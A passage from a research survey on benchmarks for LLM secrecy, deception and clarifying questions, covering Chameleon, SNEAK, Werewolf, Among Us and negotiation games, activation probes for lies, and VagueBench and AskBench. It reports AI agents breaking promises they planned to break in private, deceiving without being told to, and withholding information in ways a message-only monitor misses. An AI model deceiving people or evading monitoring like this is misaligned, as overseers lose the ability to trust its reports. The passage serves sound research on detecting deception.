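Suppose the list contains musical instruments and the secret is "piano". A player who says "pedals" shows that she knows the secret but probably gives it away. A player who says "music" gives nothing away, but the chameleon could have said the same thing.

Karabag and colleagues calculated how well such strategies can work if the informed players agree on one beforehand and the chameleon knows it. If the informed players choose their words without regard to the secret, they have a 1/4 chance of catching the chameleon, which then has a 15/16 chance of guessing wrongly, so they win 15/64 of the time, or about 23%. If every possible secret has distinct responses, the chameleon can always work out the secret, so the informed players never win.

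Strategies that reveal a little information can do slightly better than 23%. Let α be an upper limit on how much the responses for one secret differ from those for another, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence that Cicero's planner also used. With N players and K words, the informed players' chance of winning is at most

1/N + ((N − 1)/N²) × √((K − 1)α/K).

With four players and 16 words, this limit is 25% if α is 0 and about 31% if α is 0.1. Once responses become very revealing, a different limit applies. It shrinks exponentially with the number of players because each response gives the chameleon another clue.

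In the experiments, GPT-5 played the chameleon, and one model at a time filled the three informed seats for 100 games:

| Informed players | Caught the chameleon | Chameleon guessed the secret after being caught | Informed players won |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45% | 93% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 43% | 98% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35% | 83% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29% | 82% | 5% |
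| Qwen3 32B | 23% | 91% | 2% |

GPT-5 was the best at catching the chameleon but never won, because its clues revealed the secret every time. The 23% benchmark is somewhat unfair because it assumes the informed players have agreed on a plan. GPT-5 was also the strongest chameleon, and a weaker one might have missed more clues. Still, the chameleon's success after being caught is strong evidence that the models revealed too much, so they look much worse at keeping secrets here than in Sakhawat and colleagues' games, where a Holder had no ally to inform.

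*Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (2025), a technical report, also describes an experiment on a model's internal activity. Instructions to conceal more or less moved this activity along a single direction. When the researchers pushed the activity further toward concealment, the model concealed more than under any of the instructions. This may help correct overly revealing clues, but a model that hid everything would win only 23% of games.

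The Chameleon tests players on giving clues, voting and guessing the secret, while *SNEAK* (Avsian and Heck, 2026) tests only the clue. A model sees a category, a list of up to 12 words and the secret, and writes a message of no more than five words. An ally who knows the secret must pick this message out from among five decoys. An outsider who doesn't must use the message to pick the secret from the list. Language models play the ally and the outsider, and assign a probability to each option.

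If the ally gives the correct message a probability of p and the outsider gives the correct word a probability of q, then with M messages and W words,

utility = (p − 1/M)/(1 − 1/M)

leakage = (q − 1/W)/(1 − 1/W)

score = utility × (1 − leakage).

Both utility and leakage are 0 for a random guess and 1 for certainty, and the researchers count negative values as 0. For example, "rabbit" is a good clue for "hat" because magicians pull rabbits out of hats. If p is 0.8 with six messages, and q is 0.25 with 12 words, utility is 0.76, leakage is about 0.18, and the score is about 0.62. Avsian and Heck multiply the results by 100:

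| Who or what wrote the message | Utility | Leakage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91.3 | 33.8 | 59.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92.2 | 59.2 | 34.9 |
| Synonym of the category | 31.5 | 7.6 | 28.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98.5 | 75.4 | 23.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.4 | 69.2 | 22.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.5 | 49.9 | 21.0 |
| Synonym of the secret | 75.7 | 71.0 | 12.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.3 | 11.9 | 9.5 |

People helped the ally about as much as the better models did, but told the outsider much less. Seven of the nine models scored lower than a message that was just a synonym of the category. Such a synonym contains almost no evidence about the secret, yet the ally picked it more often than chance, which exposes a weakness in the test. The decoys may be so unsuitable that any relevant message stands out, which would raise everyone's utility.

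Reasoning before writing raised GPT-5.4's utility to 84.1 but also raised its leakage to 67.8, so its score barely changed. When Gemma first wrote a clue to the secret and then wrote a second clue based on the first, its leakage fell to 26.4 and its score rose to 40.8, although its utility dropped to 63.3. The same method hardly helped GPT-5.4.

Avsian and Heck also had people play the two readers. The language models agreed with the people's most common choice 88.9% of the time as the ally but only 66.7% as the outsider, so leakage is the less reliable measure. Even if language models find people's clues harder to decode than other models' clues, this is unlikely to explain all of people's advantage, because the same models recognised people's messages easily as allies.

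### The cost of control

The scripted counterpart in TERMS-Bench follows formulas that use the agent's prices, the agent's pattern of concessions and the number of rounds. It doesn't respond to arguments, so the agent gains nothing from a persuasive message or an invented rival offer. The benchmark can test whether the counterpart's words mislead the agent, but not whether the agent can persuade or mislead anyone.

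The program also doesn't learn from one negotiation to the next. A person who kept meeting the same tactic would start to expect it, but the program responds by the same formulas every time. A developer who trained an agent against it could have the same trouble that Lewis, He and their colleagues had with simulated partners.

Exact benchmarks also require simple games. Zhang and colleagues can calculate a best strategy because the parties negotiate only a price and the counterpart has three hidden traits. Karabag and colleagues' theory gives upper limits for certain kinds of strategy but doesn't identify the best possible clue. Avsian and Heck have a formula that defines a best message, but testing every phrase of up to five words is infeasible, so they use people's scores for comparison. Researchers know of no optimum against which to measure an agent in a free conversation about price,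 delivery and a warranty.

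## Measuring deception directly rather than by wins

A werewolf can win because the villagers vote badly, or lose despite lying persuasively because his partner gives them both away. In the earlier example, Bruno falsely claimed to be the seer, and the village exiled Clara, the real one. Bruno's win rate rises by the same amount whether the players who voted against Clara believed his lie or had already turned against her because she sounded nervous, in which case the lie made no difference.

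Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, ran into this problem with nine-player Werewolf. They wrote a program that estimates how likely each player is to hold each role, and showed the estimates to the agents. The village's win rate rose from 20.5% to 39.0% over 200 matched pairs of games. The agents' actions seldom matched what the estimates recommended (a consistency of about 0.21), and the village gained more when only the werewolves saw the estimates than when only the village did. It therefore seems unlikely that the village won more just because villagers used the estimates to find werewolves. Gao and colleagues leave the cause open.

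Other researchers measure deception itself. They ask listeners what they believe, label speakers' statements, search private plans for decisions to withhold information, or examine a model's internal activity.

### What listeners believe

In Among Us, crewmates carry out tasks around a map while one or two impostors try to kill them unseen. When someone finds a body, the survivors hold a meeting and vote on whom to eject. Crewmates win by finishing the tasks or ejecting every impostor. Impostors win by matching the crewmates in number or by surviving until time runs out.

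Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, turns this game into a benchmark called AmongUs-X. The software questions every living player twice in each meeting, once before anyone speaks and again just before the vote. Each player gives a probability that each of the others is an impostor, and says how it expects to vote. Mirakhor combines these answers with the true roles and the record of everyone's movements to calculate eight measures:

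| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Detection error | Average squared difference between a player's beliefs and the true roles |
| Deceptive efficacy | Average fall in crewmates' suspicion of an impostor during a meeting |
| Social influence | Change in the other players' combined voting intentions |
| Belief volatility | Change in one player's own beliefs |
| Consensus | How far a team's votes concentrate on one target |
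| Alibi grounding | Rooms a player both claimed and visited, divided by all the rooms it claimed or visited |
| Coordination | How widely teammates spread out, combined with how far their claims overlap |
| Objective viability | Harmonic mean of progress (tasks or kills) and time survived |

Suppose Ravi is the impostor and three crewmates are still alive. Before the meeting, they put the chance that he is the impostor at 20%, 30% and 40%. Afterwards, they put it at 30%, 50% and 40%. Subtracting the later estimates from the earlier ones gives −0.1, −0.2 and 0, so his deceptive efficacy is −0.1. A positive score would mean that the meeting had made him look more innocent.

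Mirakhor ran 8,718 games with 21 models from seven families. When copies of one model filled all the seats, impostors won about 26% of games, yet every model had a negative average for deceptive efficacy. Some of the results were:

| Model | Impostor win rate | Deceptive efficacy | Detection skill (1 − error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.0% | −0.023 | 0.761 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.7% | −0.020 | 0.824 |
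| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 35.0% | −0.005 | 0.777 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.0% | −0.156 | 0.836 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 15.8% | −0.167 | 0.854 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.3% | −0.112 | 0.857 |

The negative scores don't establish Mirakhor's conclusion that impostors win by killing efficiently and staying alive, without ever successfully deceiving anyone. During a meeting, crewmates pool what they have seen, so their suspicion of a guilty player should rise on average even if he lies well. If the three crewmates' suspicion of Ravi would have reached 70% had he said nothing, he did well to hold it to an average of 40%, but he still scores −0.1. To measure the effect of his words, a researcher would have to replay the meeting without them. The social influence score has the same flaw, because a player who stays silent while the others change their minds scores high.

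After a kill, the software also gives the impostor an alibi and a choice of three kinds of lie: a safe account of its movements, an accusation against a crewmate, or a false sighting of the victim. It checks every message and rejects those in which impostors confess or players describe rooms they never visited. These checks cut invented details from 26.3% of crewmates' messages to 7.8%, which makes it easier to tell lies from mistakes. They also raised the share of impostors' messages containing a deceptive alibi from 17.8% to 54.6%, so the benchmark partly tests how well a model delivers a lie that the software prepared. The software can also mark false claims about location as lies in the listeners' prompts, so even a well-told alibi may raise suspicion.

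For the comparison with win-based ratings, Mirakhor had 20 of the models play against one another in 6,798 games. A model's rating as a crewmate correlated strongly with its detection skill (0.81). Its rating as an impostor correlated only weakly with deceptive efficacy (0.22) and more strongly with objective viability (0.47). Under two other rating systems, one of them TrueSkill, the correlations were weaker, at 0.19 and 0.17 between impostor rating and deceptive efficacy, and 0.44 and 0.48 between crewmate rating and detection skill.

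Mirakhor's claim that such ratings miss deception entirely is too strong for this evidence. With 20 models, a correlation of 0.22 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.25 to 0.60. Mirakhor also describes the relationship between impostors' win rates and their deceptive efficacy in self-play as essentially flat, but the published figures for the 21 models give a correlation of about 0.65. That correlation doesn't prove that good liars win, because an impostor run by a weak model in self-play faces crewmates run by the same model, who are slow to suspect anyone. It can win often and attract little suspicion without lying well, as the figures for Llama 3.2 3B suggest.

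Mirakhor also describes detection as solved, which holds only for games with one impostor. In the six-player games with two impostors, a crewmate who gave each of the other five players a 40% chance of being an impostor would have a detection error of 0.24. The models averaged 0.251, no better than this uninformed guess. In the five-player games with one impostor, the equivalent guess would score 0.188, and the models did much better, at 0.129. The players' stated probabilities were well calibrated in games between different models, meaning that about 70% of the players they rated at 70% were impostors. But calibration alone doesn't show that the models could tell impostors from crewmates, because a player who always states the average rate is also well calibrated.

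### The effect of one accusation

AmongUs-X measures the combined effect of the messages in a meeting. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of individual messages in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* They had language models play 200 seven-player games of Werewolf and picked out 1,224 messages in which one player suspected or accused another. For each message, they gave the model under test the game record up to that point and put it in the place of a surviving player on the village's side. The model rated the accuser and the accused from −3 (strongly village) to +3 (strongly werewolf). It then read the message, along with its own ratings, and reported how far its belief about each player had shifted.

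Suppose a model in Emma's position rates Bruno −2 and Clara 0. Bruno says, "Clara is a werewolf." The model outputs a shift of +1 for Clara and −1 for Bruno, which leaves Clara at +1 and Bruno at −3. The lie helps Bruno in two ways, because Emma now suspects Clara, who is the seer, and trusts Bruno more for accusing her.

The average results were similar. Yang and colleagues tested 40 configurations of open-weight models, and found these average shifts when the accuser was in fact a werewolf:

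| Observer's earlier view of the accuser | Accused, models up to 4 billion parameters | Accused, models of 30 billion or more | Accuser, models up to 4 billion | Accuser, models of 30 billion or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | +0.72 | +1.00 | −0.58 | −0.43 |
| Neutral | +0.50 | +0.60 | −0.48 | −0.25 |
| Distrusted | +0.30 | −0.12 | −0.56 | +0.47 |

The small models became more suspicious of the accused even when they distrusted the accuser, and they came to trust the accuser more for speaking up. The large models handled distrusted accusers much better. When a player they distrusted accused someone, they became more suspicious of the accuser and slightly less suspicious of the accused.

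Accusations from trusted players moved beliefs about the accused by almost the same amount whether the accuser was a villager (0.94 points) or a werewolf (0.96). Yang and colleagues treat this as a sign that models accept such accusations too readily. That may be so, but a player who can't see the accuser's role has to go by how much they trust the accuser. Whether a shift of about one point is excessive depends on how often trusted accusers are right.

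Yang and colleagues acknowledge that showing the models their earlier ratings may also have anchored their answers. They chose this method because a model asked to start afresh might reassess the whole game instead of the one message. They didn't test closed models such as GPT or Claude, so the improvement with model size may not continue in the same way.

Measures of belief can't show that anyone lied, because a villager who honestly mistakes Clara for a werewolf may mislead Emma as badly as Bruno does.

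### Labels on statements

Labelling each statement is one way to separate lies from mistakes. WOLF, a Werewolf benchmark published by Agarwal, Rana and colleagues in 2025, does this during the game. According to Yang and colleagues, listeners assign every statement to a category of deception, and the main evaluation scores their answers as a classification task. This tests whether listeners recognise deception, but not how much a message changed their view of the speaker.

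*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* examines the kinds of deception that occurred in 1,100 games of Among Us in which every player was Llama 3.2, a model from 2024. Gemini, another model, classified deceptive statements as falsification, equivocation or concealment (leaving out relevant facts). Equivocation accounted for 91.2%, falsification for 2.2% and concealment for 0.7%, and the rest were missing or impossible to classify. One example of equivocation is "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened."

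The paper attributes this pattern to training that penalises false statements more than vague ones. Equivocation was more common in games with more ejections. The paper interprets this as a response to suspicion, but those games may also simply contain more talk. None of the three kinds of deception predicted who won.

The percentages overstate the evidence that models avoid outright lies. Gemini agreed with human coders on 86% of a sample of 50 statements, but if 2.2% of statements are falsifications, a sample of 50 contains about one, which is too few to test whether Gemini can recognise a false alibi. Vagueness is also not always deceptive, since a crewmate who was near Storage and saw little could say the same thing as the impostor.

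Many studies label messages by the speaker's role instead of labelling each statement as honest or deceptive. A detector then succeeds if it can tell werewolves' messages from villagers'. Kao and colleagues' detector for human and model games of Mafia also predicted roles rather than lies. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading this can be, using 5,404 messages from 150 games of Chinese Werewolf played by 12 models. A text classifier separated the werewolf side from ordinary villagers with 88.1% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing, a result that could be mistaken for successful lie detection.

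But the same method separated the seer, witch, hunter and guard from ordinary villagers with 89.8% accuracy, and all of these players are on the same side. A seer reports investigations and an ordinary villager has none to report, so a classifier can do well just by recognising what each role talks about. Messages from the same game could also appear in both the training and test data, which may have made the task easier.

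To reduce this problem, Cui and colleagues compared only ordinary werewolves with ordinary villagers, and the remaining differences in vocabulary were small. Werewolves used more words expressing certainty and more expressing uncertainty, but each difference was less than one dictionary match per thousand words. They also used more words that the dictionary counts as emotional, but removing a single word, *tai* ("too"), reduced that difference from 1.39 matches per thousand words to 0.02. One werewolf, for example, used *tai* to call two matching reports "too much of a coincidence", which doesn't show that the speaker felt anything.

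Human raters found clearer differences. Three people who didn't know the players' roles rated 392 messages and gave werewolves higher scores for over-explaining and for presenting themselves as trustworthy. Five language models correctly identified the speaker's side from a single message between 60.8% and 70.2% of the time. These results may reflect deception, but nobody checked whether the individual messages were true. Werewolves also know who their teammates are and have a different goal, and either could affect how they talk even when they are telling the truth.

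### Planned silence

Labels on statements can't capture a decision to say nothing, so researchers studying such decisions need a record of what the agent intended. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues obtained one by having agents in several economic games write a private plan each round, publicly announce what they would do, and then act. If the private plan already differed from the announcement, they could classify the broken promise as premeditated.

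*The Structure of Deception* (Shi, 2026) reports results for this design across six games. In one game, five diners split a restaurant bill equally and each chooses a cheap or an expensive meal. Groups of GPT-5.2 agents broke 96.7% of their commitments in this game and had planned almost all of these breaches beforehand. In another game, the same model broke 15.3%. Claude Opus 4.6's breach rate ranged from zero to 61.9% across the six games.

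A broken promise doesn't necessarily deceive anyone. The GPT-5.2 diners rated their trust in one another at about 1.0 to 1.2 on a scale from 1 to 5, so they probably didn't believe one another's promises. When one Llama 4 Maverick agent joined four GPT-5.2 agents, it tended to choose the cheap meal after the others promised to do so. The same sort of false promise that was harmless among the GPT-5.2 agents, who ignored it, hurt the Llama agent, which earned an average of 0.82 per round while the others earned 2.37.

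The three-stage design may also encourage the planning it measures. In one-shot games where the researchers assigned the announcements, most models broke promises without mentioning any deception in their reasoning. Shi suggests that agents given a planning stage use it to plan deception too.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues removed the compulsory announcements in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*. They put GPT-5.4 agents in a simulated settlement where they gathered resources, pursued goals described in a story and could talk freely or stay silent. No prompt mentioned deception or strategy. Over 6,000 observations of one agent in one round, 61% to 93% of the rounds with premeditated deception contained no deceptive message, because the agents had planned to withhold information. Someone who monitored only the messages would have missed those rounds.

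Agents with shared goals deceived in 28.65% of their messages, more than agents with competing goals (21.65%) or a mixture (19.31%). Counting deception per opportunity instead of per message made the gap between the first two groups much larger, because competitors withdrew from conversation and hoarded resources. The ratio of impulsive to premeditated rounds of deception was about 4:1 for agents with shared goals and 1:4 for competitors. Some of the unplanned deception may therefore have been error, such as an agent misreporting what it had found.

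The figures for silence depend on reading the agents' private plans, so they would miss an agent that planned to withhold something but didn't write this down. Researchers also need to decide when silence is deceptive. AgentDecept judges this by whether the situation called for disclosure. By that standard, a competitor that keeps quiet about its food supply may be no more deceptive than a seller who keeps her lowest price to herself. The finding also comes from a single model.

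### Probes of internal activity

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these numbers. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability, such as the probability that the model is lying. It learns the weights from labelled examples.

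Games can supply labeled examples of deception because the software records every player's role. In 2025, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso published a text version of Among Us for measuring and detecting deception. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) used the Among Us harness to generate some of the 163,016 transcripts in a dataset for training probes.

Hollinsworth and colleagues define a knowing falsehood as a statement that the model believes is false. For most of their examples, they infer what the model believes from evidence earlier in the transcript. Bruno's claim to be the seer would qualify because his prompt assigns him the werewolf role, provided the model hasn't forgotten that.

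A probe trained on werewolves and villagers could learn to recognise the speaker's role instead of falsehood, as Cui and colleagues' classifier did. Researchers can guard against this by including true and false statements from both sides. Bruno tells the truth when he says that Felix is dead but lies when he claims to be the seer. Emma tells the truth when she calls herself a villager, but she might falsely claim to be the seer to draw the werewolves away from Clara. A probe for falsehood should respond only to the two false claims, while a probe for roles would respond to everything Bruno says. Hollinsworth and colleagues' question-and-answer examples similarly combine an honest or deceptive first answer with an honest or deceptive reply to a follow-up question.

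Even a perfect probe of this kind would miss much of the deception described above. Hollinsworth and colleagues deliberately exclude true but misleading statements, so equivocation wouldn't count, and a silent agent makes no statement to classify. Their main tests concern computer agents and models with hidden goals, so strong results there don't show how well probes would work on game players. Probes also require access to a model's activations, which companies usually don't give outside researchers for closed models.

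### Lies told under instructions

Most of these models had prompts that cast them as werewolves or impostors, or at least gave them a reason to mislead. Their lies show that they can deceive, but may be poor evidence that they tend to deceive without such a prompt.

Lying is part of the game in Werewolf, and Cui and colleagues describe werewolves' talk as role-prescribed communication. *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions* (2025) notes that behavior that would count as scheming against a user may overlap with legitimate persuasion in a negotiation. Lying is even more clearly part of the design in AmongUs-X, where the software offers the impostor a choice of lies and rejects confessions.

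There is also some evidence that models don't lie readily on their own. Hollinsworth and colleagues used games, instructions to lie and disreputable personas to generate examples of deception because, they say, models rarely deceive spontaneously. Several teams in the MindGames competition found that their models tended to avoid lying outright, even when playing mafiosi. Claude Opus 4.6 broke no promises in one economic game and most of its promises in another, so a model's behavior in any one game is a poor guide to its general tendency to deceive.

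However, a prompt can assign a role and a goal without telling the model to lie. If the model then lies, it has chosen to do so as a means to its goal. Deployed agents also receive roles and goals. A company might tell a purchasing agent to get the lowest price and never mention honesty, which puts the agent in much the same position as the buyer who falsely said it had only 70. No agent in Shi and colleagues' settlement was assigned to lie, yet the GPT-5.4 agents sent deceptive messages, some of which may have been mistakes.

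Models also respond differently to the same instructions. In Zhu and colleagues' negotiations, for example, the judges found far more lies by Gemini 3 Pro than by Grok-4. That difference may come from how freely the models improvise as well as from how willing they are to lie.

An instructed lie is therefore good evidence that a model can deceive, but only weak evidence that it would deceive without being told to. A stronger test would keep the role, stakes and conversation the same and change only what the prompt says about honesty. The prompt could require honesty, permit lying or mention neither. Lying to win after being told to be honest would be much stronger evidence of a tendency to deceive than lying with permission. *LieCraft*, by Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, also aims to overcome limitations of earlier game-based tests.

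Cui and colleagues came partway to such a test. They took 200 moments from recorded games and had six models write the next message, first as an ordinary villager and then as a werewolf instructed to speak like a villager. The werewolf prompt increased expressions of certainty by 0.164 matches per hundred words, even though the public conversation was identical. But the prompt changed both the model's identity and its instructions about how to speak, and the researchers didn't check whether the new messages were false. The experiment shows that the prompt affects a model's language, but not whether the model would lie without it.

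## Counterparts who withhold information but do not deceive

In benchmarks where the counterpart withholds information but doesn't deceive, the agent doesn't have to detect lies. If it fails to learn something, such as a traveller's preference not to fly at 7 a.m., it probably asked the wrong questions or none at all.

*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,000 requests to a commercial AI assistant and found that more than half lacked critical information. The models tested asked for the missing information in fewer than 11% of those cases.

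### How a simulated user decides what to reveal

To test whether an assistant asks the right questions, researchers need to know what the user left out. VagueBench, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, therefore starts with complete requests from real people. Language models list each request's goals and details, then rewrite it in two vaguer forms. One obscures only what the user wants done, while the other also removes most of the details.

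A simulated user, played by the language model GLM-5.1, receives the complete request and a table of the hidden facts. It follows five release rules:

1. If a question matches a hidden fact in meaning, the user states that fact briefly.
2. If a question matches nothing, the user gives an uninformative reply, such as "you decide for me".
3. The user never volunteers a fact. A broad question about "any requirements" releases only what it precisely matches.
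4. Each fact counts once. If the assistant asks about it again, the user repeats it or says that it has already come up.
5. If one question matches several facts, the user states them all.

Suppose the traveller wants to find a flight to Lisbon on Friday that leaves after noon, costs less than €150 and includes a checked bag, but types only "Lisbon flight Friday". Her message omits four facts: her goal (she might have wanted to check a flight's status), the departure time, the price limit and the checked bag.

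The assistant asks the traveler when she would like to leave and how much she wants to spend. These questions match two facts she has, so she gives both. Asked whether she wants a window seat, she says she has no preference. When the assistant asks about her budget again, she says she has already mentioned it. The assistant then recommends a €120 flight at 1:15 p.m. that allows only hand luggage. She hasn't mentioned her bag because the assistant didn't ask about luggage.

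The second rule can accidentally make a user who is supposed to be honest give a false answer. If the assistant had asked what she was bringing and GLM-5.1 had failed to connect the question with the checked bag, she might have said she had no preference.

### Scoring the questions and the result

VagueBench divides the number of hidden facts the assistant obtained by the number of turns it spent asking. In the example, the assistant obtained two facts in three turns, for a score of 0.67.

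A second score, coverage, compares the final answer with everything in the complete request. The recommendation fits five of the six facts (the goal, Lisbon, Friday, the time and the price) and adds one unsupported assumption, that she has only hand luggage. Precision and recall are both 5/6, so the coverage score, their F1, is 0.83. The score is high even though she can't use the ticket. Coverage counts every fact equally and also gives credit for facts that were in the original request or that the assistant guessed.

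To find out whether the assistant solved the user's problem, researchers need a task with a correct answer. *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) provides such tasks in AskBench, a benchmark made by removing information from existing exam-style questions. For example, a question about a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and acute chest pain becomes one about "a patient" with chest pain. The assistant has three turns and must answer by the last. The benchmark records whether the answer is correct, whether the assistant first obtained everything on a list of missing facts, and whether it kept asking after it had them all.

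### Asking too little, or at the wrong times

Zhang and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None asked about more than 8.8% of the requests with an obscured goal, or more than 10.8% of the vaguest ones. Larger models did not consistently do better.

Two people who judged a sample of 100 vague requests thought at least 96% of them called for a question. However, they saw the complete request beside each vague one, so they already knew what was missing. VagueBench is also strict about what counts as asking. If a model recommends three flights and then asks whether the times are suitable, the benchmark counts this as an answer and ends the conversation, even though a real traveller could reply that she has a bag to check.

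The researchers then tried several ways to make one model, Qwen3.5-27B, ask more often:

| Version of the model | Asked when the goal was obscured | Asked when most details were also missing | Asked when nothing was missing | Coverage on the vaguest requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.38 |
| Encouraged to ask | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% | 0.50 |
| Using a method that plans questions to reduce uncertainty | 58.8% | 62.4% | 56.4% | 0.49 |
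| Trained to imitate the best conversations | 82.0% | 85.6% | 6.4% | 0.63 |
| Trained with DialogGRPO, the researchers' own method | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% | 0.67 |

Encouraging the model to ask questions made it ask more often, but it questioned users with complete requests about as often as users with vague ones. Both forms of training taught it to tell these requests apart.

DialogGRPO begins by mapping possible conversations, with each point on the map representing the set of facts the assistant has learned so far. At each point, a stronger model that can see the hidden facts proposes several questions, and the simulated user answers them. A question's reward combines the number of new facts it produces with the average final score of conversations that continue from there. Training then favours questions with higher rewards than the alternatives at the same point. When the final-score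 part of the reward was removed, coverage fell by 0.06 to 0.07, apparently because the model chose questions that produced new facts immediately over ones that led to better answers.

The training and the test used the same kind of simulated user, so the improvement may be smaller with real people. Zhang and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound because people may give partial answers, change the subject or refuse to elaborate. The trained model also completed 24.7% of tasks in a separate set of simulated booking conversations, up from 11.4% before training. GPT-5.4 completed 39.9% without this training, so success on those tasks also depends on other skills.

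### Right answers without the missing facts

In AskBench, a model can get the right answer without asking for the missing information. The table compares accuracy on the four original tests with accuracy on 400 questions from which Zhao and colleagues removed information. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

| Model | Correct on complete questions | Correct on incomplete questions | Obtained every missing fact before answering |
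|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.6% | 56.7% | 12.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.6% | 49.5% | 11.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.7% | 33.2% | 21.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to ask | 74.3% | 61.5% | 67.9% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro answered more than half of the incomplete questions correctly, but it seldom obtained all the missing facts. Some questions were multiple-choice, so a knowledgeable model could often guess the answer. The researchers also checked 50 questions and found some whose answers didn't depend on the removed information. Accuracy alone would therefore make Gemini look much better at asking for missing information than it was.

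Training made the small Qwen model much better at asking useful questions, and it asked an unnecessary question in only 3% of conversations. Its accuracy rose by 28.3 percentage points on incomplete questions, but it also rose by 18.6 points on complete questions, where it had nothing to ask. Some of the gain on incomplete questions therefore probably came from better answering. One language model judged the conversations in both training and the main test, but the trained model kept its advantage when the researchers used a different judge.

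### Knowing when to stop

If models fail to ask only because their developers trained them to answer directly, they should do well when their instructions make clarification the whole task. *Ask Before You Optimize* (Ge, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests this with OR-Clarify, a benchmark of 100 business problems that someone wants to turn into mathematical models. One problem might involve planning a courier's route without saying whether the courier must return to the starting point. A model that assumes a round trip without asking may solve the wrong problem.

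The agent can ask questions for up to 20 turns or declare that it is ready to build the model. The problems contain 178 hidden facts in total, each ranked by how much it affects the mathematics. An agent succeeds on a problem only if it asks about every important hidden fact before declaring itself ready.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest success rate of the four models, at 58.3%. When the agents had to offer possible answers with each question, GPT-5.5 succeeded 44.9% of the time and asked an average of 2.2 questions. The agents were strongly encouraged to ask questions but often stopped too soon. A model also has to identify what information it lacks, so a tendency to avoid interrupting the user can't fully explain this.

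Ge and colleagues tried to help the agent with a method called InterOPT. Before each turn, the agent searches the conversation for open decisions, such as whether a deadline is strict, and adds them to a running list. It then drafts three questions about items on the list and picks one. With suggested answers, InterOPT raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's success rate from 50.6% to 67.5%, but it also raised the number of questions per problem from 2.4 to 10.0.

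With free-form questions, the same method raised success only from 47.2% to 53.8%. A simpler method that interviews the user about objectives, decisions and limits reached 58.3% with about as many questions as InterOPT. InterOPT's agent declared itself ready in nearly every free-form run, and a judge found that it had done so too early in 40.6% of them. The list didn't prevent this because the agent could stop while items were still open, or overlook a gap and never list it.

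### When the simulated user gives away too much

All these scores depend on the simulated user revealing no more than it should. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) studied an assistant that asks questions before generating an image. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between 1 and 15 details from each, and had a simulated user answer from the full description. The assistant was supposed to ask for one detail at a time.

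When the number of questions equalled the number of hidden details, an untrained Qwen3-8B recovered 27.7% of the details and a trained version recovered 78.2%. Without asking questions, they recovered 14.8% and 13.6% respectively, so the improvement came from the conversation and not from better guesses. But training also made the questions 22 to 37 words longer on average and the answers 7 to 10 words longer. A longer answer may reveal several details while counting as only one question, so the researchers also audited how often the simulated user gave one hidden detail per answer, and only when asked for it.

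An answer may contain several hidden details because the assistant asked about all of them, which VagueBench's fifth rule allows, or because the user added some that the assistant didn't ask for. Only the second case is a leak, but both affect a score based on the number of questions.

Suppose a request has eight hidden details and two assistants ask four questions each. All four of the first assistant's questions concern a hidden detail, but only two of the second's do. If the user reveals only what is asked, the first assistant recovers four details and the second recovers two. If the user also adds one unrequested detail to every answer, the first recovers eight and the second recovers six. The first assistant still asked twice as many useful questions, but it now recovers only a third more details.

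Leaks do more harm in training if some kinds of question produce more of them. For example, a long, rambling question might draw a long reply that leaks more, and the assistant would learn to ramble instead of working out what the user had left unsaid.

Ge and colleagues guard against leaks by crediting the agent only for facts it asked about. In their free-form test of InterOPT, the user disclosed several hidden facts at once in only about one in 39 replies. This rule works for counting recovered facts, but it wouldn't be enough in AskBench, where a leaked fact can still help the assistant reach the correct answer.

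The best check on a simulated user is a test with real people. Pranav M R and colleagues had 76 participants describe a photograph they could see and answer the assistant's questions for as long as they liked. Each used both versions of the assistant:

| Average per image | Untrained assistant | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
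| Words in the conversation | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

People also gave the trained assistant longer answers, by about 17 words each, so the longer replies in the simulation weren't just a fault in the simulated user. The assistant seems to have learned to ask questions that get people to say more. The gain in similarity nearly doubled, but both gains are small on a scale where identical images score 1. The participants could look at the photograph throughout, whereas someone still deciding what they want may not have a ready answer.

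### Groups in which nobody knows what matters

The traveller would mention her noon limit if she realised the assistant needed to know it. In a hidden-profile task from social psychology, each member of a group holds a fact that the others lack, and nobody knows that their fact is unique or important. The facts that everyone shares point to the wrong decision.

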